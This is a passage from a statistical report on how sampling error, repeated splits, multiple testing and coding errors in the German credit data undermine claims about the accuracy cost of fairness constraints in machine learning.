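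Solving the formula for the accuracy loss gives the smallest loss that each test set can detect with 80% power. At q = 10%, this is 0.7 points on Adult and 5.1 points on a 300-row German credit test set. A classifier with 75% accuracy on German credit beats the constant predictor by only five points, so a test set of this size can reliably detect a loss only if the constraint removes practically all of that advantage. Cross-validation tests on all 1,000 borrowers, which lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 2.8 points. This figure is a little too low, because the models trained in cross-validation share most of their data.

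### Why fairness gaps are harder to measure than accuracy

A gap between two groups, a and b, has a standard error that depends on the size of each group:

Standard error of a gap = √(p(a)(1 − p(a)) / n(a) + p(b)(1 − p(b)) / n(b))

Here p is a group's rate of positive predictions and n is the number of people used to calculate it. For the demographic parity gap, n counts everyone in the group, while for the equal opportunity gap it counts only those whose true label is positive, who can be very few.

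According to UCI's notes, Becker and Kohavi split Adult at random, so its test set should include about 590 women and 3,300 men who earn over $50,000. A German credit test set of 300 should include, on average, about 57 borrowers aged 25 or younger, of whom 33 repaid on time and 24 did not. A random split can easily contain as few as 46 of these younger borrowers or as many as 68.

The margins below assume plausible rates for each group.

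| Gap | People in the smaller group | People in the larger group | Assumed rates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, demographic parity | 5,400 | 10,900 | 20%, 20% | ±1.3 points |
| Adult, sex, equal opportunity | 590 | 3,300 | 50%, 60% | ±4.4 points |
| German credit, age, demographic parity | 57 | 243 | 70%, 85% | ±13 points |
| German credit, age, equal opportunity | 33 | 177 | 80%, 90% | ±14 points |
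| German credit, age, false positive rates | 24 | 66 | 50%, 50% | ±23 points |

The smaller group accounts for most of the sampling error. Even with unlimited data on men who earn over $50,000, the margin of error for Adult's equal opportunity gap would only shrink from ±4.4 points to ±4.0.

Even on Adult, a classifier that treats men and women differently can go undetected. Adult's test set gives 80% power to detect an equal opportunity gap of about 6 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 2 points with the same power would require about 5,750 women who earn over $50,000, and a test set of nearly 160,000 people to include that many.

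Researchers can compare two methods' gaps more precisely if they test both on the same people. Suppose two methods make different predictions for 10% of the women who earn more than $50,000 and 5% of the men who do. The difference between their equal opportunity gaps then has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points. The gaps Li and colleagues measured with correlation tuning and postprocessing differed by only 0.9 points, so one standard test set would be too small to establish which method leaves the smaller gap. It would easily be large enough to establish a 1.9-point difference in their accuracy.

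*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It considered two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up 20% of the people, and 20% of each group was truly positive. A 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point required at least 96,000 labelled cases. The formula above gives 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower rate. With true positive rates close to 50%, as for women on Adult, it would give about 300,000.

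Ji and colleagues also drew small samples, of 50 to 200 people, from four real datasets, 1,000 times for each size. The measured gap in true positive rates was often two or three times the true gap, and in many samples it had the wrong sign. To reduce this error, they add data on unlabelled people. The model's scores for these people indicate how often its predictions are likely to be right, and a small labelled sample is used to correct the scores separately for each group. This is useful to a company with many customers and few known outcomes, but helps less on Adult and German credit, where every row already has a label.

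Another remedy is to sample the smaller group more heavily. If half of the 3,890 high earners in Adult's test set were women, the margin for the equal opportunity gap would be ±3.1 points instead of ±4.4. Group sizes also matter during training. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how closely a designer with limited data can approach the best possible fairness-accuracy curve. They show that limited data affects the groups unequally and work out how best to divide a sample between them.

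### Will a constraint that holds in the sample hold in the population?

Sampling error also affects whether a classifier meets its fairness constraint. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that a classifier trained to just meet a constraint on its training data violates it in the population about half the time, even with a large sample, because the true gap is as likely to be above the measured one as below it.

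They replace the constraint with a stricter one that is roughly equivalent to this:

Measured gap + 1.645 × standard error ≤ permitted gap

For a fairness constraint to hold in the population with a probability of about 95%, a researcher has to subtract a margin for sampling error from the permitted gap and aim for the result. Suppose a researcher training on Adult permits an equal opportunity gap of 5 points between the sexes. The training set has about 1,180 women and 6,610 men above $50,000, so the margin is about 2.6 points, and the researcher has to aim for a gap of 2.4. For demographic parity, the margin is only 0.8 points. On 700 rows of German credit, with age as the protected attribute, the margin for equal opportunity is about 8 points, so even aiming for a gap of zero would not keep the population gap within 5 points with that probability. Aiming for a smaller gap usually lowers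 accuracy further, so part of the accuracy loss comes from allowing for sampling error.

The whole fairness-accuracy curve is also subject to sampling error. Taufiq and colleagues tested a single trained model on two random draws of test data from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. One of the resulting curves looked worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. If a paper had presented the curves as two different methods, a reader would probably have preferred one method to the other.

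Taufiq and colleagues therefore put an interval around the curve. They train one neural network that takes the weight on fairness as an input, so they can trace the curve without training hundreds of models. On separate data, they calculate margins of error for accuracy and for the fairness gap at each weight, and combine these into a range for the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy. A method whose gap lies above this range is probably less fair than it could be at that accuracy, but if the gap is within the range, any apparent shortfall may be due to sampling error in the test set.

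### Testing very small groups

Subgroups defined by several traits at once, such as Black women over 65, can be too small for the formulas above to be reliable. Ferrara and colleagues designed a test for demographic parity whose method depends on the subgroup's size. It first counts the positive and negative predictions inside the subgroup and those outside it.

If every cell contains at least 30 people, the procedure uses a Wald test. The test divides the measured gap by its standard error (from the formula above) and reports a violation if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

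If any cell contains fewer than 30 people, the procedure uses a Bayesian calculation. It starts by treating all possible sizes of the four cells as equally plausible, then updates this distribution with the counts. It draws many sets of cell sizes from the updated distribution and computes the gap for each. It reports a violation if the interval containing the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

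The intervals for four subgroups of Adult show why the second method is needed. A negative gap means the subgroup gets fewer positive predictions than everyone else.

| Subgroup | People | Wald interval, in points | Bayesian interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
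| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is just over a point wide, narrower than the one for 1,522 Black people. The classifier gave both girls a negative prediction, so their measured rate is 0%, p(1 − p) is zero, and the formula treats the rate as known exactly. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the test set, gave the same misleading interval. The Bayesian interval is almost 70 points wide, which better reflects how uncertain a rate based on two people is. For the larger subgroups, the Wald and Bayesian intervals are nearly the same.

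Across all subgroups and 20 splits of Adult, the procedure reported 1,097 violations with the switch set at 30 people. The total was almost the same for any setting from 10 to 1,000. Setting the switch at 1, which applies the Wald test to nearly every subgroup, added 62 violations, most of which were probably false alarms.

Some subgroups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if 90% of all predictions are negative, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, for the test to find it disadvantaged. If half of all predictions are negative, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 9 negative predictions. On Adult, where about 80% of predictions are negative, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 16 people. The 12 Asian or Pacific Islander men are below this minimum, so the test could not have found them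 disadvantaged however the classifier treated them. Ferrara (2026) calls this range of sizes the "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

The choice of test can matter as much as the size of the group. *FairTree* (2026), which introduces a method for finding subgroups that a model serves badly, simulated samples of 500 people with a smaller group of 50 to 250. Its preferred test kept high power when the smaller group was only 100 people (20% of the sample), while a permutation test had low power at every group size.

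Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with the common practice of reporting a violation whenever the gap exceeds 10 points. Unlike their procedure, the 10-point limit flagged some small subgroups in Adult whose gaps could easily be due to chance, and passed some large subgroups whose gaps were smaller than 10 points but clearly real.

This is a good argument for reporting intervals, but a weaker one for dropping the fixed limit. With enough people, even a gap of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant, whether or not it was large enough to matter. The procedure also doesn't correct for the number of subgroups it tests. Five races, four age bands and two sexes can form 89 subgroups, which would produce four or five false alarms per split if there were no real gaps. False alarms can't explain all of the roughly 55 violations per split on Adult, but they could explain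 some of them. Equal opportunity is even harder to test this way, because only the truly positive members of each subgroup count, which makes the intervals wider.

### Repeated splits and random seeds

Many papers repeat an experiment on several random splits and treat the results as independent measurements. For example, *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (Badran, Côté and colleagues, 2022) split Adult, German credit and COMPAS ten times each, with 30% of the rows for testing, and then applied the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes independent measurements.

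The differences from repeated random splits are not independent, because every split uses the same people. Any two test sets of 300 drawn from the 1,000 German borrowers share about 90 people, and the corresponding training sets of 700 share about 490. If the 1,000 borrowers happen to favour one method, every split will tend to favour it. Dietterich tested a paired t test on such differences and concluded that it ["should never be used"]. For algorithms fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half five times, using each half once for training and once for testing.

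Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, object that most tests ignore how results vary with the choice of training set, and they propose a correction. DigiMatChem's *corrected_resampled_ttest*, a piece of research software, implements it as follows, where m is the number of splits and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods:

Variance of the mean difference ≈ (1/m + test rows / training rows) × s²

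The ordinary t test uses only the 1/m term. Suppose a constraint lowers accuracy on German credit by an average of 1.5 points over ten splits, and the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 2 points.

| | Ordinary t test | Corrected t test |
|---|---|---|
| Factor multiplying s² | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1/10 + 300/700 = 0.53 |
| Standard error | 0.63 points | 1.45 points |
| Mean difference / standard error | 2.4 | 1.0 |
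| Threshold for significance | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Result | Significant | Not significant |

More splits make the ordinary test worse. With 100 splits, its standard error would fall to 0.2 points, as if the extra splits had added thousands of new borrowers to the data. The corrected standard error could never fall below 1.3 points, because the term for the shared data doesn't shrink as the number of splits grows.

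The spread of results over random seeds can also be mistaken for sampling error. A seed fixes the random choices a program makes, such as the starting weights of a neural network. If a researcher trains a model with ten seeds and tests every version on the same people, the spread measures how much the training varies, but not how much the results would change with a different test set. For example, logistic regression normally gives the same model whatever the seed, so its spread over seeds is zero, but its accuracy on 300 German borrowers still has a margin of about ±5 points. In some papers the seed also changes the split between training and test data, so readers have to check what a "±" refers to.

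### Testing many methods and reporting the best

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Li and colleagues compared eight methods. If a researcher tests eight methods that have no effect on accuracy, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is about 34%. With 17 methods, as in Chen and colleagues' study, it is about 58%. These figures assume independent tests. The chances are somewhat lower on a shared test set because the errors partly coincide. Researchers can guard against these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of methods, which for eight methods raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors.

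Picking the method with the best test result also exaggerates how good it is. The best of eight equally good methods will on average look about 1.4 standard errors better than it is. At q = 10%, this bias is about 0.35 points on Adult and 2.6 points on a 300-row German credit test set. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the method on separate validation data and using the test set only once.

The way a group is defined can cause the same problem. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), a comparison of fairness methods on seven loan datasets, divides borrowers at age 25. It follows a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders, who found that this cut-off gave the largest difference between the age groups. Many papers on German credit use it. The difference in base rates is 14.9 points, with a margin of error of almost ±8 points that would be wider if it accounted for the search for a cut-off. Because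 this cut-off gave the largest difference in these 1,000 loans, the difference among the bank's other customers was probably smaller.

### When "not significant" doesn't mean "no cost"

Badran and colleagues report that two of their three methods improved fairness without compromising accuracy, because the test found no significant loss. They measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies. On Adult, one of these two methods, reweighting the training data, lowered the F1 score of a random forest from 0.451 to 0.412. That drop may be due to chance, but a drop of that size is not evidence that reweighting leaves the F1 score unchanged.

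A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no cost and asks whether the data contradict it. A small test set rarely contradicts anything, so the less data a researcher has, the easier it is to find "no significant loss". An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest cost that would be negligible, say 1 point, and then tries to reject the claim that the true difference is at least that large. The procedure has three steps:

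1. Choose the negligible difference before seeing the results.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the accuracy cost, which is the measured cost ± 1.645 × √(q/n).
3. Conclude that the classifiers are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1 points.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one against a large loss and one against a large gain, each at the 5% level. If only a loss matters, only the upper end of the interval needs checking.

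Here are four invented results, with both intervals in percentage points.

| Test set | Measured cost | q | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 16,281 people | 0.4 | 5% | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | A real cost, but negligible |
| Adult, 16,281 people | 1.9 | 10% | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.3 | A real cost of more than 1 point |
| German credit, 300 people | 0.3 | 10% | −3.2 to 3.9 | −2.7 to 3.3 | Neither a cost nor equivalence established |
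| German credit, 300 people | 4.0 | 10% | 0.4 to 7.6 | 1.0 to 7.0 | A real cost of uncertain size |

The third result is the easiest to misreport. An accuracy loss of 0.3 points, or one borrower in 300, looks negligible, but the true loss could be above 3 points.

Establishing that two models' accuracies are within 1 point of each other takes slightly more data than detecting a 1-point loss. If the true loss is zero and q is 10%, a researcher needs about 8,600 test cases for an 80% chance of establishing this. Adult's test set is large enough, but with 300 German borrowers, even a measured loss of zero would establish equivalence only to within 3 points.

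## What can 1,000 German loans show about the cost of fairness?

The margins of error for German credit are calculated as if its 1,000 borrowers were a random sample of some population, but the borrowers were not randomly sampled from the bank's applicants, or even from the people who got loans. More rows drawn in the same way would narrow the margins, but it would still be hard to translate a drop in accuracy into a lender's losses.

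### Who the borrowers were

Hypo Bank most likely made the loans, according to Fabris and colleagues. Its employee Walter Häußler used the data for a PhD thesis in the late 1970s. The bank had approved all 1,000 borrowers, so the dataset contains no rejected applicants.

This limits what a fairness measure can detect. Suppose the clerks held young applicants to a stricter standard than older ones. The young people who got loans would then be safer borrowers than young applicants in general. A classifier could show no equal opportunity gap among the people in the dataset, even though the clerks had refused young applicants who would have repaid.

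Leaving out the refused applicants can also make a classifier less accurate. Parnitzke (2003), in *Kreditscoring unter Stichprobenselektion*, a thesis at Humboldt University in Berlin, estimated this effect by pretending that the 1,000 borrowers were a random sample of applicants. A first scoring model, fitted to 250 of them, refused the lowest-scoring quarter of a training set of about 600. Parnitzke then trained one logistic model on the whole training set and another on the 450 or so who had passed, and tested both on the remaining borrowers. Over 100 repetitions, the model trained on everyone was right for 69.0% of people and the other for 68.0%. (Both are slightly worse than the constant predictor's 70%, probably because the models used only seven columns and had to refuse a quarter of the people tested.)

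The one-point loss was an average over 100 repetitions. In 23 of them, the model trained on the smaller group correctly accepted more good borrowers than the other model, and in another 11 it correctly accepted the same number. Both models refused the same number of people, so whichever accepted more good borrowers was also more accurate. A researcher who tried only one split would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no loss, or even a gain. Many of the accuracy losses measured on Adult are also about one point.

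Parnitzke also tried to recover the lost accuracy by giving more weight to borrowers who had only just passed the first model. This recovered about 1.1 points on simulated data but only 0.01 points on the German loans.

### Correcting for the extra bad loans

Even among approved borrowers, far fewer than 30% of loans went bad. Parnitzke gives the usual share as 3 to 7%, and UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, describes the bad loans as heavily oversampled. That range is for such loans in general and was not counted from this bank's books, so the calculations below use 5% as a plausible middle value.

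A classifier trained on the dataset learns that bad loans are common and overestimates everybody's risk. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of a bad loan divided by the probability of a good one:

Real odds = predicted odds × (real overall odds / overall odds in the dataset)

The odds of a bad loan in the dataset are 30/70, or 0.429. At a real rate of 5%, they are 5/95, or 0.053, which is about 8.1 times smaller. A borrower with a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1. Dividing by 8.1 gives corrected odds of 0.123, which is a risk of 11%.

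| Risk of a bad loan predicted from the dataset | If 3% of real loans are bad | If 5% are bad | If 7% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 50% | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| 80% | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 39% | 53% | 61% |

The formula assumes that whoever drew the sample picked at random from the bank's bad loans and, separately, from its good ones. If they favored some kinds of borrower, no single factor can correct for that bias.

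Oversampling bad loans also inflates the difference between groups, and therefore the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint. In the dataset, 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or younger had a bad loan, compared with 27.2% of older borrowers. At a real overall rate of 5%, the same data imply rates of 8.2% for the younger group and 4.4% for the older one. The difference shrinks from 14.9 percentage points to 3.8, and a perfect predictor would lose 0.6 points of accuracy under demographic parity instead of 2.8.

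The change is larger for a real classifier. The most accurate rule refuses a borrower only if the risk of a bad loan is above 50%. If the real rate of bad loans is 5%, that threshold corresponds to a predicted risk of 89% in the dataset, which few borrowers are likely to exceed. The most accurate classifier for the bank's actual customers would therefore approve nearly everyone. Its approval rates would barely differ between age groups, and closing the remaining gap would hardly reduce accuracy. In that sense, most of the accuracy loss that researchers can measure on German credit comes from the extra bad loans added to the dataset.

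### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the lender's loss

A bank would judge a scoring system by what its mistakes cost, not by whether it approves nearly everyone with 95% accuracy. That is presumably why the dataset came with a cost matrix, which assigns 5 to accepting a bad borrower and 1 to refusing a good one.

Classifiers can rank in opposite orders by the matrix and by accuracy, and the ranking also depends on the rate of bad loans. Here are two invented classifiers, alongside the policies of approving everybody and refusing everybody.

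| Rule | Bad borrowers refused | Good borrowers refused | Accuracy on the dataset | Cost per 1,000 loans, 30% bad | Cost per 1,000 loans, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0% | 0% | 70.0% | 1,500 | 250 |
| Lenient classifier | 45% | 12% | 75.1% | 909 | 252 |
| Strict classifier | 80% | 35% | 69.5% | 545 | 383 |
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 700 | 950 |

The lenient classifier has the highest accuracy. When 30% of loans are bad, the strict classifier costs the lender far less, even though it is less accurate than the constant predictor. The lenient classifier costs more than rejecting every applicant. When 5% of loans are bad, approving everyone costs slightly less than the other policies.

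It isn't clear which of the two cost columns the matrix was meant for. The UCI Machine Learning Repository states that the dataset "requires use of a cost matrix" but doesn't explain how the matrix was derived. If 5% of real loans are bad, each good loan in the dataset represents about eight times as many real loans as each bad one. Plain accuracy weights every row equally, so in terms of the bank's real lending, accepting a bad borrower already counts about eight times as much as refusing a good one. Applying the 5-to-1 matrix as well raises this ratio to about 41 to 1.

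The label makes the figure of 5 even harder to interpret. According to Fabris and colleagues, "bad" covers everything from late payment to default. A borrower who paid some instalments late but eventually repaid in full probably cost the bank little, perhaps less than refusing a good customer would have.

A classifier can meet a fairness constraint by approving more applicants from one group or fewer from the other. Suppose it approves a smaller share of young borrowers than of older ones. One method closes the gap by approving young borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying, and another by refusing older borrowers with the same chance. Neither changes expected accuracy, but under the cost matrix the first costs the lender 2 units per changed decision and the second saves 2. If a paper reports only accuracy, the two methods will look equally good for the lender.

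The borrowers' interests differ again. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a study of how to trade performance against fairness when several parties have a stake in a decision, gives borrowers their own scores on German credit. A borrower gains 10 by getting a loan and repaying it, loses 5 by getting one and failing to repay, and loses 1 if refused a loan they would have repaid. On average, a loan is better for the borrower than a refusal if the chance of repayment is above 5/16, or 31%. Under the lender's matrix, that chance must be above 5/6, or 83%. When it falls between these two figures, approval helps the borrower and hurts the lender, and a single accuracy figure measures neither effect.

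In the same study, the lender's profit on a repaid loan grows with the loan's size and length. This is more realistic than a fixed cost per mistake, but German credit doesn't include the actual loan sizes. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release, the credit amounts come from an unknown transformation that preserved only their order. A loan listed at 6,000 marks was larger than one listed at 3,000, but nobody can tell whether it was twice as large. Profits calculated from this column are therefore not amounts in marks.

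### What the codes really stand for

Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, found in 2019 that the documentation of the German credit data in use since 1994 was badly wrong, and she donated the corrected release. Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German description of the data prepared for a statistics textbook, may help explain the errors. The numbers in the data are points based on the judgement of experienced loan officers. For example, a customer who had repaid earlier loans from the bank without trouble got 4 points for credit history, and one who had been slow to pay got 0. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's 1994 code table has mostly the same descriptions but attaches many of them to the wrong numbers.

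The Hamburg description also lists the percentage of the 300 bad loans and of the 700 good loans that fell into each category. The last two columns below are calculated from those percentages.

| Column and code | Meaning in the 1994 documentation | Corrected meaning | Loans | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year or more | 394 | 88% |
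| Checking account, 1 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 274 | 51% |
| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | Earlier loans at this bank repaid properly | 293 | 83% |
| Credit history, 0 | No earlier loans, or all repaid properly | Slow payment in the past | 40 | 38% |
| Purpose, 3 | Radio or television | Furniture | 280 | 78% |
| Property, 1 | Real estate | None, or unknown | 282 | 79% |

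With the 1994 labels, the data appear to show that customers with critical accounts are excellent credit risks and that having no checking account is better than having one. Anyone who used the dataset to show that a model's reasoning is sensible would have encountered these patterns. Fabris and colleagues advise against using the 1994 version for research on explaining models.

The errors affect the two borrowers described at the start of this report. The 67-year-old described as a homeowner was a tenant, and both loans were for furniture, not for a radio or television.

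Most of these mistakes don't affect accuracies, gaps or the accuracy lost to fairness constraints. A learning algorithm that treats the codes as categories receives the same input whether code 3 means a television or a sofa. Fabris and colleagues make this point about the foreign-worker column. The 1994 documentation reversed the column's two codes, which made it seem that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank were German.

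Mislabeling foreign workers can reverse the conclusion that someone draws from the table. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) proposes judging fairness by predicting what would happen to people if they belonged to another group. It reports that about 69% of foreign workers had good credit, and that 84% would have been judged good risks had they been citizens with otherwise the same characteristics, so it concludes that there may be discrimination against foreign workers. But by the Hamburg percentages, 33 of the 37 foreign workers, or 89%, had good loans, and the 69% belongs to everyone else. The paper's arithmetic may well be right, but the 84% would then be an estimate of how Germans would have been judged as foreign workers, based on only 37 actual foreign workers.

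Foreign workers may have repaid so well because the clerks approved only the safest of them. The same explanation might fit another odd pattern, which remains after the labels are corrected. Borrowers who owned real estate got the most points for property, yet only 56% of their loans were good, compared with 79% for borrowers with no known property. If the clerks demanded strong evidence of reliability from people who owned nothing, those they approved would have been unusually reliable. Larger loans to property owners could also explain the gap, and the 1,000 rows alone aren't enough to settle the question. Either way, a researcher can't check the corrected labels just by asking whether the pattern looks plausible.

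The mislabelled codes affect calculations only when a researcher relies on their meaning, for example to merge categories that seem similar, rank them from worst to best, or define protected groups. These steps change the algorithm's input. German credit has done the most damage in fairness research when the codes were used to define protected groups.

### The column that doesn't record sex

German credit combines sex and marital status in one column. Researchers have separated the two using the 1994 code table, which assigns every code to either men or women. In the corrected table, code 2 covers women who were married, separated or divorced, as well as single men.

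If the codes are loan officers' points, the two groups overlap because the officers gave both 2 points, and they became indistinguishable once the points replaced the original categories. Code 4 belongs to single women, although the 1994 table assigns it to married and widowed men. The percentages from Universität Hamburg are given separately for each group, so they show what the usual extraction does.

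| True group | Loans | Bad loans | Base rate (share good) | Sex according to the 1994 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men | 50 | 20 | 60.0% | Male |
| Single men | 204 | 75 | 63.2% | Female |
| Married or widowed men | 548 | 146 | 73.4% | Male |
| Married, divorced or separated women | 106 | 34 | 67.9% | Female |
| Single women | 92 | 25 | 72.8% | Male |
| All men | 802 | 241 | 70.0% | |
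| All women | 198 | 59 | 70.2% | |

Of the 310 borrowers labelled as women in the fairness literature, 204 were single men. The 690 labelled as men include 92 women. The extracted sex label is therefore wrong for 296 of the 1,000 borrowers, whereas labelling everyone as male would be wrong for only 198.

More importantly, the difference in base rate between the sexes nearly disappears. As coded, the base rate is 7.5 points lower for women than for men, but in the true groups it is about a quarter of a point higher. The accuracy that a perfect predictor would lose by satisfying demographic parity between the sexes falls from 2.3 points to about 0.05, or half a borrower in 1,000. The dataset therefore contains no evidence of a difference between the sexes among the bank's customers, though there may have been one in either direction, because with only 198 women the margin of error is about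 ±7 points.

These totals don't make the column usable, because they don't show which of the people with code 2 were women. Sex is certain for the other 690 borrowers, but all the women among them are single and none of the men are, so comparing them would mix up sex and marital status. A test set of 30% of the rows would also include only about 28 of these women.

Women and men in the dataset did equally well, but the false difference between them has led to contradictory findings about which sex did worse. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) accepts the usual extraction, in which women default more often, and finds that several scoring models treat the sexes unfairly. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* reports a good rating for 72% of women and about 65% of men, and suggests there may be a bias against men. These percentages match the usual base rates with the sexes swapped, so the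 paper probably uses the opposite reading of the codes.

At least one paper has used the wrong share of women in a calculation. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) calculates a lower limit on a woman's probability of being included in a dataset by comparing the share of women in the dataset with their share of the population. For German credit, it uses 31% women and the German population of 1994, about two decades after the loans, and gets 0.421. With the corrected share of 19.8% and the same population figures, the limit would be 0.23.

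The false sex variable also partly reflects age. Le Quy and colleagues modelled how the columns of German credit depend on one another and found a direct link between sex and age. That link may have little to do with sex, because the extraction groups single men with the women, and single men are usually younger than the married or widowed men it classes as male.

Suppose a fairness constraint raises the approval rate of the 310 applicants labeled as women by 7.5 points, or about 23 extra loans. If the method spreads these loans evenly across that group, about 15 go to single men and 8 to women. The approval rate then rises by 4.0 points for all the actual women in the data and 1.9 points for all the actual men. The 92 single women get none of these loans because the method counts them as men. The constraint would still hold for the two groups as labeled, so the result would support a claim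 that the method can equalize two groups, but not a claim about men and women.

Researchers are still extracting sex from the dataset, although the correction has been public since 2019. *First-See-Then-Design* (April 2026) does so "following prior work", coding female as 0 and male as 1. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025), which presents a way of adjusting data to make groups more alike, names gender and age as the attributes to examine and finds the groups unbalanced in size. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) uses 11 of the 20 columns, chosen partly to look for bias. One of them is personal status, which it describes as marital status with five values, but the corrected column has four codes that combine marital status with sex.

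Researchers copy an earlier paper's data preparation to make their results comparable, but here the practice has kept an error in use for years after the correction. Fabris and colleagues recommend that fairness research stop using the variable, and call any experiment based on it "noisy at best". That description seems too mild, because the variable identifies sex less accurately than labeling everyone a man would.

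### Age as the usable alternative

Age doesn't have this problem, because the file records it in years and the correction didn't change it. The borrowers range from 19 to 75, with a median age of 33. The Hamburg percentages give the following base rates.

| Age | Loans | Base rate (share good) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or younger | 190 | 57.9% |
| 26 to 39 | 511 | 72.2% |
| 40 to 59 | 248 | 73.8% |
| 60 to 64 | 28 | 75.0% |
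| 65 or older | 23 | 73.9% |

The youngest borrowers repaid less often than the rest, and the base rate hardly changes with age after that. This gives some support to the usual cut-off at 25, although Kamiran and Calders chose it because it produced the largest difference. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* instead divides borrowers into three age bands, the youngest of which runs up to about 37, and predicts good credit for 68% of that band and 75% of the next. This 7-point difference is half the one found with a cut-off at 25, because the youngest band includes many people in their thirties who repaid about as often as older borrowers.

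A researcher who uses age should therefore fix the cut-off before looking at the results, or report several. Age is recorded correctly, but using it doesn't make the sample any bigger. With cross-validation, which tests on all 1,000 borrowers in turn, the margin of error on the demographic parity gap between borrowers aged 25 or under and older borrowers is about ±7 points. The true gap must be about 10 points to be detected reliably, or about 11 for equal opportunity.

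### How accurate are classifiers on German credit?

In published results, classifiers on German credit are at most a few percentage points more accurate than the constant predictor, so a fairness constraint can remove little accuracy.

| Study | Model | Splits | Test cases | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Advantage over the constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | Boosted trees | 20 | About 330 | 76.3% | 2.3 points | 6.3 points |
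| *Sparse Least Squares Low Rank Kernel Machines* | Radial basis function network | 100 | 300 | 75.3% | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| *Sparse Least Squares Low Rank Kernel Machines* | Many such networks combined | 100 | 300 | 72.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Parnitzke | Logistic model, seven columns | 100 | About 400 | 69.0% | Not given | −1.0 points |

The two middle rows are older results that *Sparse Least Squares Low Rank Kernel Machines* (2019) quotes for comparison with its own method. The first row comes from a simple neural network that compares each case with a few typical points, and the second comes from many such networks combined using AdaBoost.

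For a single split with about 330 test cases, an accuracy of 76.3% has a margin of error of ±4.6 points. An advantage of 6.3 points is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The two networks differ in accuracy by 2.8 points, and neither has a fairness constraint. Even that difference may be noise, depending on how often the networks disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the test cases, the corrected margin of error for an average over 100 splits is about ±2.4 points, slightly less than the difference. If they disagree on 20%, the margin is about ±3.4 points, which is more than the difference. On this dataset, the accuracy of two unconstrained learning algorithms can differ by more than a strong fairness constraint typically lowers accuracy on Adult, and it still isn't certain that one algorithm is better than the other.

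Suppose a classifier's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower for young borrowers than for older ones, and a fairness constraint on age closes the gap by approving more of the young. A test set of 300 has about 57 young borrowers, so the constraint changes the decision for eight or nine people. The measured change in accuracy depends entirely on whether those people repaid.

If the fairness constraint leads to nine more approvals, each for an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying, the expected loss is about 1.8 correct decisions, or 0.6 points of accuracy. But the measured result could easily be a loss of five correct decisions or a gain of one. The loss would be significant under McNemar's test only if at least eight of the nine applicants failed to repay, a drop of at least 2.3 points. That would happen in about 7% of test sets. The other 93% would produce the familiar finding that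 the method improved fairness with no significant loss of accuracy.

Reliably detecting a true accuracy loss of 0.6 points would take about 6,200 test cases. Even cross-validation on all 1,000 borrowers could reliably detect only a loss of about 1.5 points or more, over twice the expected loss. A study using German credit is therefore likely to detect no trade-off, whether or not one exists. That result can't support further conclusions, such as that a method bases its decisions on fairer financial reasons.

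The dataset is more useful for identifying methods that perform very badly, such as one whose accuracy falls well below 70% across many splits or one that doesn't reduce a large gap between age groups at all.

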